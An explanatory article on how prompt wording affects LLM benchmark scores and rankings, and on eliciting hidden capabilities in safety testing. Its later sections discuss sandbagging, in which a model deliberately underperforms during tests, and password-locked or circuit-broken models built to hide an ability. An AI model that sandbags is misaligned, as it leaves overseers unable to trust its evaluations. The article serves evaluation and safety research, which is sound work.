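Sharing information this way matters because each prompt is tested on so few questions. An average MMLU subject has about 250 questions, and in its smallest setting PromptEval used 200 answers per subject, or two for each of the 100 prompts. With two answers, a prompt's raw accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. PromptEval estimates each question's difficulty from the results of every prompt tested on it. Its stronger versions also use features of each prompt, such as its use of colons or a numerical summary of its meaning, so that results for one prompt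 inform the estimates for similar ones. A sampling rule keeps the number of trials roughly equal across prompts and across questions.

The result is a distribution of scores, from which an evaluator can read any quantile. The median describes a typical prompt. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer might achieve, and the 5% quantile as what an inexperienced user might get. On MMLU, PromptEval estimated such quantiles accurately with about as many answers as two ordinary evaluations require. Estimating the median took the fewest answers, and estimating the extremes took more. Across all their benchmarks, the researchers put the total at two to four evaluations' worth of answers.

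PromptEval assumes that a stronger prompt is stronger on every question. Real prompts help on some questions and hurt on others, which the variance formula in Messing's study allows for. This affects predictions of individual answers more than estimates of a prompt's overall score, where the effects partly cancel. The estimates also describe only the prompts that the evaluator supplies. If all 100 differ only in minor punctuation, a narrow distribution of scores is no evidence that the model would perform well with a different instruction.

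Maia Polo and colleagues also ran all 100 templates in full on 15 open models. Each model's score on the whole of MMLU varied fairly little between templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. (Nearly all of Kostić's 23 models also kept their places on MMLU when synonyms replaced words in the questions.) Within single subjects, most models had an average spread of around 10 points. Much of that could be chance. If accuracy were near 60% and the correlation between templates were 0.8, the scores of 100 equally good templates on 250 questions would typically spread over about 7 points. A ranking based on thousands of questions is therefore much safer than one based on a single subject such as econometrics.

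Rankings were less stable when a language model did the scoring. GPT-4o-mini judged four models of similar ability under 100 wordings of its instructions, and the models' order changed under 36% of the wordings.

### Choosing how many prompts to run

*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many prompts an evaluation needs for a meaningful result. It treats each prompt as a random draw from all wordings with the same meaning, and applies this method to five frontier models. In the simplest case, the error from the choice of prompts is divided by the square root of the number of prompts, as in Messing's formula. If scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 4 points, the error is 4 points with one prompt and 1 point with 16. The predictions that Habba and colleagues released for *DOVE* can help evaluators decide how many prompts to use.

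*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) recommends reporting three kinds of accuracy for each benchmark. Strict accuracy counts a question only if the model answers it correctly under every paraphrase, expected accuracy averages over the paraphrases, and the third measure counts any question the model gets right at least once. A question answered correctly under eight of ten paraphrases contributes 0, 0.8 and 1 respectively.

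The generous measure lets the best wording differ from question to question, as Cao's best-case figures did, whereas Mizrahi's maximum uses the same prompt for every question. If a model answers half the questions correctly under one prompt and the other half under another, its maximum is 50%, but it scores 100% on the generous measure. The strict and generous figures both depend on the number of paraphrases, as does the spread between prompts. With enough paraphrases, even a model that guesses afresh each time will get nearly every multiple-choice question right at least once.

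### Rankings before and after optimisation

Companies that pick a model for one task usually care about how well it performs with a tuned prompt, and a ranking based on a shared prompt may not predict this well. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, tested this with five models from 2024, which they had to leave anonymous, on eight datasets, three public and five from the software company SAP. They used TextGrad to revise the instruction separately for each model, with GPT-4o as the critic.

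They compared the two rankings for each dataset with Kendall's τ, which Kostić and colleagues also used. If C pairs of models keep their order and D pairs switch, then without ties

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Five models make ten pairs, so each switched pair lowers τ by 0.2. Reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give 0 on average. The results were:

| Dataset | Test examples | τ |
|---|---|---|
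| Routing requests to a digital assistant | 158 | 0.95 |
| Questions about product documentation | 61 | 0.53 |
| MMLU, five subjects | 833 | 0.40 |
| Extracting data from delivery notes | 96 | 0.40 |
| GSM8K | 300 | 0.11 |
| Turning requests into database queries | 56 | 0.00 |
| OpenbookQA | 500 | −0.11 |
| Consultancy questions | 74 | −0.40 |
| Average | | 0.23 |

An average of 0.23 means that about six in ten pairs of models kept their order, compared with the five in ten expected from unrelated rankings. Sadjoli and colleagues conclude that prompt optimisation greatly affects rankings and should be standard when choosing a model for an application.

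Five models are too few to establish that. If the eight datasets are a random sample of tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about −0.1 to 0.6, which includes both no agreement and a fair amount. Many of the models also had nearly equal scores before optimisation. On the consultancy questions, four of the five started within 2.4 points of each other, a gap equal to a total of seven steps on the judge's five-point scale across all 74 answers. Their order could easily have changed with a different but equally good prompt. The study didn't test such a prompt as a control, and it ran each optimisation only once, so it can't separate the effect of optimising the prompt from the effect of simply changing it.

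Two datasets have further problems. The test set for database queries contains the training examples, which may have helped the model that gained 10 points there. For MMLU, the published table repeats GSM8K's figures in three of its four columns, so readers can't check the τ of 0.40.

Some score changes are much too large to be due to chance. On delivery notes, Model B rose from 24.6% to 73.1% because the optimised prompt stopped it from filling in fields with "null". On GSM8K, Model D rose from 81.3% to 93.0% and from joint third place to first. The scorer on that task takes the last whole number in the response as the answer. In one example, Model D correctly worked out that 91 trees were left but ended with "after 10 years", so the scorer recorded 10. The new prompt told Model D to put the final answer at the end. A scorer that could find the answer elsewhere in the response might have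 raised Model D's score and rank without any change to the prompt or the model's arithmetic.

Sadjoli and colleagues also used MIPRO to optimise instructions and demonstrations together on the three public datasets, where the average τ was 0.36. The same procedure produced all the optimised scores for a task, but it did not work equally well for every model. On GSM8K, Model C scored 92.7% with random demonstrations and 82.3% with optimised ones, so anyone choosing a model would have kept the random ones.

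### Six models on the HELM leaderboard

Aali and colleagues tried five ways of prompting on seven HELM benchmarks, four of them medical. They took HELM's zero-shot prompt as the baseline and then put the same instruction in DSPy's layout, first without and then with a request for step-by-step reasoning. The other two methods also searched for a better prompt. One tried random combinations of demonstrations, and the other was MIPROv2. Neither search used the test questions. These were the average scores over the seven benchmarks:

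| Model | HELM's prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Best of the five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 64.0% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 59.0% | 60.4% |

The best method raised scores by about 6 points on average, and most of that gain came from asking models to reason step by step. The average score across all six models rose from 60.5% to 61.4% with DSPy's prompt layout alone, to 66.2% with step-by-step reasoning, and to 66.3% with prompt optimisers. The optimisers added more than 1,700 tokens to prompts, while the step-by-step version added 164.

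o3 Mini gained least, probably because it is a reasoning model and works through problems whether or not the prompt asks it to. HELM's prompt therefore put the other five at a disadvantage. Its lead over Claude was 6.1 points with that prompt and 3.4 when each had its best one. A single shared prompt that lets every model reason removes most of the imbalance without any search.

The six models in the table rank in the same order in every column, and they did so under all five methods. Aali and colleagues report rank changes only within individual benchmarks, five of the seven in all, and some are too small to mean much. On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini led Claude by 0.8 points, or eight questions in 1,000, with HELM's prompt and trailed it by 2.2 points with the best prompts. The researchers picked those prompts by their test scores, from one run each. Choosing them this way could by itself add most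 of a point to a model's result.

Other changes are substantial. On MedCalc-Bench, where models calculate medical values from a patient's notes, o3 Mini led Claude by 34.0% to 21.0%. With the step-by-step prompt, Claude scored 35.3% and o3 Mini 34.2%. On GSM8K, GPT-4o gained almost 10 points and overtook Gemini, whose score barely rose.

The choice of optimiser can also change which model ranks higher. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini scored 75.3% and GPT-4o 68.7% with MIPROv2. With GEPA, which the researchers ran as an additional check, GPT-4o scored 73.2% and Gemini 69.5%. Each model had its own optimised prompt in both cases, so optimising prompts separately doesn't produce a single true ranking. Each score reflects both the model and the optimiser, as the *DSPy* paper's proposal implies.

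Optimising the prompt for only one model makes a comparison misleading. Aali and colleagues optimised the prompt for Qwen3 4B on IFEval, an instruction-following test, and the model's score rose from 65.4% to 78.8%. They point out that this is slightly above DeepSeek-R1's 78.4% on HELM's public leaderboard and close to GPT-4o's 81.7%. This illustrates how much prompting can help a small model, but it doesn't show that Qwen follows instructions as well as the other two, because they were tested with HELM's ordinary prompt and might have improved too.

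### When developers choose their own prompts

Some leaderboards, such as MTEB, let the people who submit a model choose its prompt. MTEB is a benchmark for embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Search engines use these models to match questions with documents, and many of the models now accept a short instruction that describes the task. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) tested six such models on 11 MTEB datasets, with about 40 instructions for each dataset.

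Kostiuk and Enevoldsen ranked the six models by Borda count, in which a model earns points on each dataset for every model it beats. With the default prompts, bge-large was fifth. When it had its best instruction on each dataset and the others kept their defaults, it moved up to third. When one model had its best instructions and the other five had their worst, any of the six could take first place, including bge-small, which had been last with the defaults. They present this as an upper limit on manipulation, since nobody who submits a model controls the prompts of its competitors. It could still happen when researchers run all the models themselves and tune prompts only for their own.

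The move from fifth to third is more realistic, because a developer could cause it without any dishonesty by trying several instructions and submitting the one that worked best. Most of the models' published scores were above the median for the 40 instructions. Such selection could explain this, but developers may also have trained their models with the instructions they later submitted. In that case, the published score fairly describes the model as they meant people to use it. On some datasets, the BGE models' published scores were instead near the bottom of the range or below it.

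Nobody can tell these cases apart without knowing which prompts a developer tried, and developers have often not published even the final prompt. Mizrahi and colleagues note that the 2023 reports on LLaMA, PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini did not disclose the instruction templates used to obtain their scores. Developers have a reason to withhold templates, because published test material can leak into training data, but outsiders then cannot repeat the measurement. Public benchmarks such as HELM publish their templates, but these may not show the full prompt a commercial model receives, because the provider can add its own text.

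### What a comparison has to report

A fair comparison needs, at a minimum, to report the complete prompt for each model: any system message, the instruction, the demonstrations in their order, and the layout. It also needs to report the settings, especially the response length limit, because changing that limit changed the ranking of the optimisers in Han and Kim's experiment.

If evaluators chose a prompt by its results, readers also need to know how many candidates and rollouts they used, which model wrote the prompts, and which questions decided the winner, with confirmation that none of those questions are in the test set. Aali and colleagues warn that leaderboards will otherwise reward whoever searches hardest for a prompt. Du and colleagues found that the winning prompt often changes with the sample of questions, and they recommend treating prompt evaluation as a statistical estimation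 problem. In practice, this means repeating the search and reporting how much the results vary.

The scorer needs the same openness, including its code and some raw responses, as the case of the 91 trees shows. The last requirement is the spread of scores over prompts, separately from the error due to the choice of questions. For the two invented models, a sufficient report could look like this:

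| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared prompt | 71% | 62% |
| Own optimised prompt, 1,000 new questions | 72% ± 3 | 78% ± 3 |
| Median over 100 prompts | 71% | 65% |
| 5% and 95% quantiles over those prompts | 69% and 73% | 51% and 78% |
| Search for each model | 40 candidates, 200 validation questions, three runs | The same |
| Scorer | Language model with reference answers, code published | The same |

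So B is the better choice for someone who will tune the prompt, and A is safer for everyone else. On a benchmark the size of MMLU, the shared prompt and the final test each take one full evaluation, and estimating the distribution with PromptEval takes two to four. The search is extra, but the most expensive optimisation run in the HELM study cost less than $10.

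## What a prompted score says about a model's abilities

Safety testers often want to know whether a particular model can do something dangerous at all, such as write a working cyberattack. Success in a valid test shows that the model can do the task with that prompt, but failure doesn't show that it can't do the task, because it might have succeeded with another prompt.

### Why a score is a lower bound

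Let T be the set of all prompts that someone could fairly use for a task. The model's capability on the questions X is its score with the best of them:

C(m, X) = maximum of A(m, t, X) over all prompts t in T

No prompt in T can score above this maximum, so each prompt's score is a lower bound on capability. Trying more prompts can raise the bound, but failing to raise it does not establish an upper bound, because T contains far more prompts than anyone can test. Some lower bounds are nearly useless, such as Qwen3-4B's score on GSM8K with the prompt that made it answer before reasoning.

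Sampling error can push a measured score above the true maximum. A score of 60% on 200 new questions has a standard error of 3.5 points, and subtracting 1.645 standard errors gives a 95% lower confidence bound of 54%. Guessing also inflates scores. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses at random among four options on the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/4 on average, so a score of 40% may mean that it can answer only 20% without guessing.

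Contamination, where a model has already seen the test answers in training, is harder to correct for. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists signs of contamination in its guidelines on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. These signs include long verbatim quotation from a known solution and a high score alongside poor reasoning. A surprisingly high score alone is not enough to exclude a task. METR is also wary of letting testers dismiss successes as flukes, because a developer could do this to make a model look safer.

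A prompt can leak answers or the scoring rule. APE's instruction to capitalise a word got full marks on a rhyming task, but that score is not evidence that the model can rhyme. Whether a prompt belongs in T depends on the claim being tested. GEPA's list of the Banking77 categories is fair if the claim is that the model can sort questions into known categories, but not if the claim is that it can work out the categories itself.

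### Interpreting failures

METR recommends reading the failed runs and treating them according to their cause. Some failures have little to do with ability, such as a refusal, a badly formatted answer or a bug that cuts off the instructions. Testers should fix these even during the final test, or count the run as a success. If the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept, testers should try to fix the problem on practice tasks but let any failures in the final test stand. Some fixes help on one task and hurt on another. Careful checking, for example, prevents mistakes but can use up the token budget. Testers can handle these cases in either of the two ways above, as long as they decide which before the final test.

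This sorting requires judgement, and METR describes its recommendations as reasoned guesses that it had not yet tried in a full evaluation.

A model that fails every test attempt with one prompt may still sometimes succeed with it. If a model fails n independent attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate with that prompt is about 3/n, or 5% after 60 failures. That rate may be enough for an attacker who can check each result. At 5% per attempt, the chance of at least one success is 40% in ten attempts and 92% in fifty.

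### Best performance and typical behaviour

A model's best performance may say little about how it responds to the prompts people ordinarily write. Measuring typical performance requires a sample of ordinary prompts, chosen before anyone has seen the results. If w(t) is the share of users who write prompt t, then

typical performance = sum over all t of w(t) × A(m, t, X)

Suppose a model answers 90% of medical questions correctly with a prompt that one user in a hundred would write, and 60% with the prompts everyone else would write. Its best score is 90%, and its average score across users is 60.3%. A prompt optimiser helps find the best score, but the score from its winning prompt is a poor estimate of the average.

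Typical behaviour matters especially in alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as people intend. Honesty is a tendency, so testers want to know how often a model lies as well as whether some prompt can make it lie. If they test only one wording, they can't tell a general tendency from a reaction to that wording.

In 2026, a group of trainees on an AI safety course spent five days studying this problem. They tested 14 models of widely differing ability on honesty, attempts at persuasion, and sycophancy (the habit of telling users what they want to hear). They started with seven prompts: two for honesty, two for persuasion and three for sycophancy. GPT-4o-mini wrote 26 kinds of variation on them, from typing errors and formatting changes to changes of sentiment and framing. Each model answered the original prompts 20 times and each variation four times, and other language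 models scored the responses.

The trainees expected more capable models to be steadier and deeper changes to have larger effects. Neither trend was clear in the results, but the design could detect only large effects. In the honesty test, each variation produced eight responses per model, compared with 40 for the original prompts. If a model is honest half the time, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 19 points. Many scores were also close to 0 or 1, where they could move in only one direction.

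Of the 26 variations, presenting the request as hypothetical stood out because it consistently increased sycophancy, though less in more capable models. But weak Llama models account for much of that relationship with capability, and the trainees acknowledge that they singled out one result from many. With three tests per variation, about four of the 78 comparisons would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

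The trainees also found that, on the sycophancy test, rewording a prompt changed almost all the models' scores more than rerunning the same prompt did. Most models showed the same pattern on the other two tests, though less clearly. Wording therefore probably affects these evaluations, but the study doesn't show which changes matter. The final run cost about $80. Using four times as many starting prompts would roughly halve the standard errors and cost about $320.

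### Guidance on elicitation

In guidance for safety testers, prompting is one of several techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The minimum METR recommends includes fine-tuning the model to follow instructions and use tools, letting it reason step by step, and giving it a command line. It also includes scaffolding, which is software that runs the model in a loop and helps it manage long tasks. METR suggests using the prompt to supply general facts the model lacks, such as the date or how its tools work.

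In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, summarises how it runs these experiments. Its researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study and try every prompting technique that could improve performance. They report failed experiments internally so that colleagues don't repeat them. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would have. Those gains can come from tools and scaffolding as well as wording, so they don't show what a better prompt alone can do.

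The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Signatories commit to "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Their elicitation must match the skill of likely misusers and the tools the model will have in use, and must reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability during a test. The code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Signing is voluntary, but the law behind the code is binding. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2026 as the start of the European Commission's enforcement powers.

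The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) allows evaluators to revise prompts by hand or with an optimiser. They should record every change, the reason for it and its effect, including settings they later discarded. They must score all models the same way, but can use different prompts if the aim is to find out what each model can do.

| Guidance | Prompting | Tools and scaffolding | Fine-tuning | More computation |
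|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Step-by-step reasoning, missing general facts | Required | Required, at a basic level | Suggested |
| AI Security Institute | All techniques that could help | Yes | Not in its summary | Several answers per question, models that criticise each other |
| *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NAAIMES | By hand or with an optimiser | Left mostly to other guidance | Not among its main techniques | Higher reasoning effort, repeated trials |

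None of these documents specifies how many prompts a thorough search requires. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulation should require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate. They think many of these assumptions cannot currently be justified well.

### What developers report

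The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight companies published about elicitation, meaning the techniques they used to draw out a model's abilities in tests. Anthropic reported revising prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 after analysing failures in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also reported using tools and a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained without the usual refusals. Google DeepMind reported prompt engineering for Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 10 and 50 attempts at cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI listed prompting, scaffolding and custom training for GPT-5 but didn't specify which evaluations used which. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba mentioned no elicitation techniques, although they may have used some.

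OpenAI acknowledges that a model may be able to do more than a test shows. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's rules for severe risks, quotes the company as saying that any one-time elicitation is "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The commentary objects that the whole point of a safety test is to find an upper bound. The objection identifies a real gap, but more prompting can't establish an upper bound. A claim that a model is safe needs further evidence, such as a wide margin between its score and the level that would cause concern. OpenAI has since begun work on another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

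### Prompting and fine-tuning on models with a hidden ability

Testers usually don't know a model's true ability, so they can't check whether their elicitation worked. Researchers can get around this by deliberately hiding an ability. For example, a password-locked model is trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Circuit breaking is a different kind of training that disrupts the model's internal states on chosen material.

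*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) applied both to Mistral models and then tried to recover the ability without the password. One prompting method, prefilling, supplies the beginning of the model's response. The other gives five demonstrations. The study also fine-tuned the models, either through a small set of added weights (LoRA) or by changing all the weights, and tested its own way of altering them. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five trials for the methods that change weights:

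| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruction-tuned | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five demonstrations | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Fine-tuning, added weights | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| The study's own method | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

On the password-locked models, five demonstrations beat fine-tuning by 19 to 34 points. The percentages are consistent with a test of 370 questions. With that many questions, a score near 57% has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the choice of questions can't explain gaps that large.

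The averages understate what a tester could get from fine-tuning, because a tester would keep the best of several trials. LoRA's results on the locked base model varied by about 12 points between trials. If that is a standard deviation and the results follow a normal distribution, the best of five trials would average about 53%, which is still below the 58% from demonstrations.

The choice of prompting method mattered most on the circuit-broken base model, where demonstrations reached 27% and prefilling 61%. A tester who had tried only demonstrations would have missed more than half of the ability that prefilling recovered. Fine-tuning recovered nearly as much as prefilling. On the instruction-tuned version, neither prompting method reached 30%, while LoRA averaged 34% and the study's own method 39%.

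No method was best on all four models, so testers need to try both prompting and fine-tuning and keep the highest valid score. The experiment can't show which would work better on an ability that nobody hid deliberately. Fine-tuning's place in the table could also change with a different set of training examples.

### When a prompt search is worth its cost

Reading the failed responses should come before any automatic prompt search, because it takes little time and can reveal refusals, cut-off answers and unreadable formats, which a person can often fix with one edit. A search makes more sense when the remaining failures suggest that the model misunderstands the task, and when there are enough examples to choose a prompt on one set and test it on another. If the model lacks facts that differ from question to question, or can't run the code it writes, tools or fine-tuning are more likely to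 help.

A prompt search is also more valuable when the score is close to a level that would change a decision. If extra safeguards become necessary at 60%, a model at 55% could cross that line with a modestly better prompt, but a model at 10% would need a much larger improvement. If a search costs $100 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a mistake, it is worth running when the mistake would cost more than $100,000.

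Anthropic relied on this kind of distance between its models and its capability thresholds in 2024. The page for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets rules for managing dangerous capabilities, records that some evaluations had lacked step-by-step prompting or best-of-N (generating several answers and keeping the best). The company judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low. An employee who had worked on the policy clarified in a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that under-elicitation had been significant, but the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. That argument weakens as models improve, and it requires an estimate of how much improvement better elicitation could bring.

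What an evaluation should include also depends on who might misuse the model. People who can reach it only through a company's interface may be limited to prompts and their own tools, so a prompt search covers much of what they could do. If the developer has published the weights or someone has stolen them, anyone who has them can also fine-tune the model, so the evaluation should include fine-tuning.

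### Reporting a search that found nothing

Suppose a search tries 40 prompts on 200 questions. On 400 new questions, the best-scoring prompt from the search gets 32% and the starting prompt gets 31%. If the two prompts' marks on each question have a correlation of 0.6, the difference has a standard error of 2.1 points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 5. The evaluator can report that the prompt the search found probably adds no more than 5 points, but the result doesn't rule out that a prompt the search didn't try would add 30.

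The report should therefore give the results of the discarded settings, describe the remaining failures and list the techniques nobody tried, along with the search details that any comparison of optimised prompts needs. METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, and ideally a second team then tries to find one.

If a search fails to find an ability, that is stronger evidence that the model lacks it when the same procedure has already found an ability known to be there. METR suggests checking this by running the whole evaluation on a password-locked model. The faulty GSM8K prompt was an accidental test of this kind. GEPA failed it, so an evaluator who relied on that search alone would have badly underestimated Qwen3-4B.
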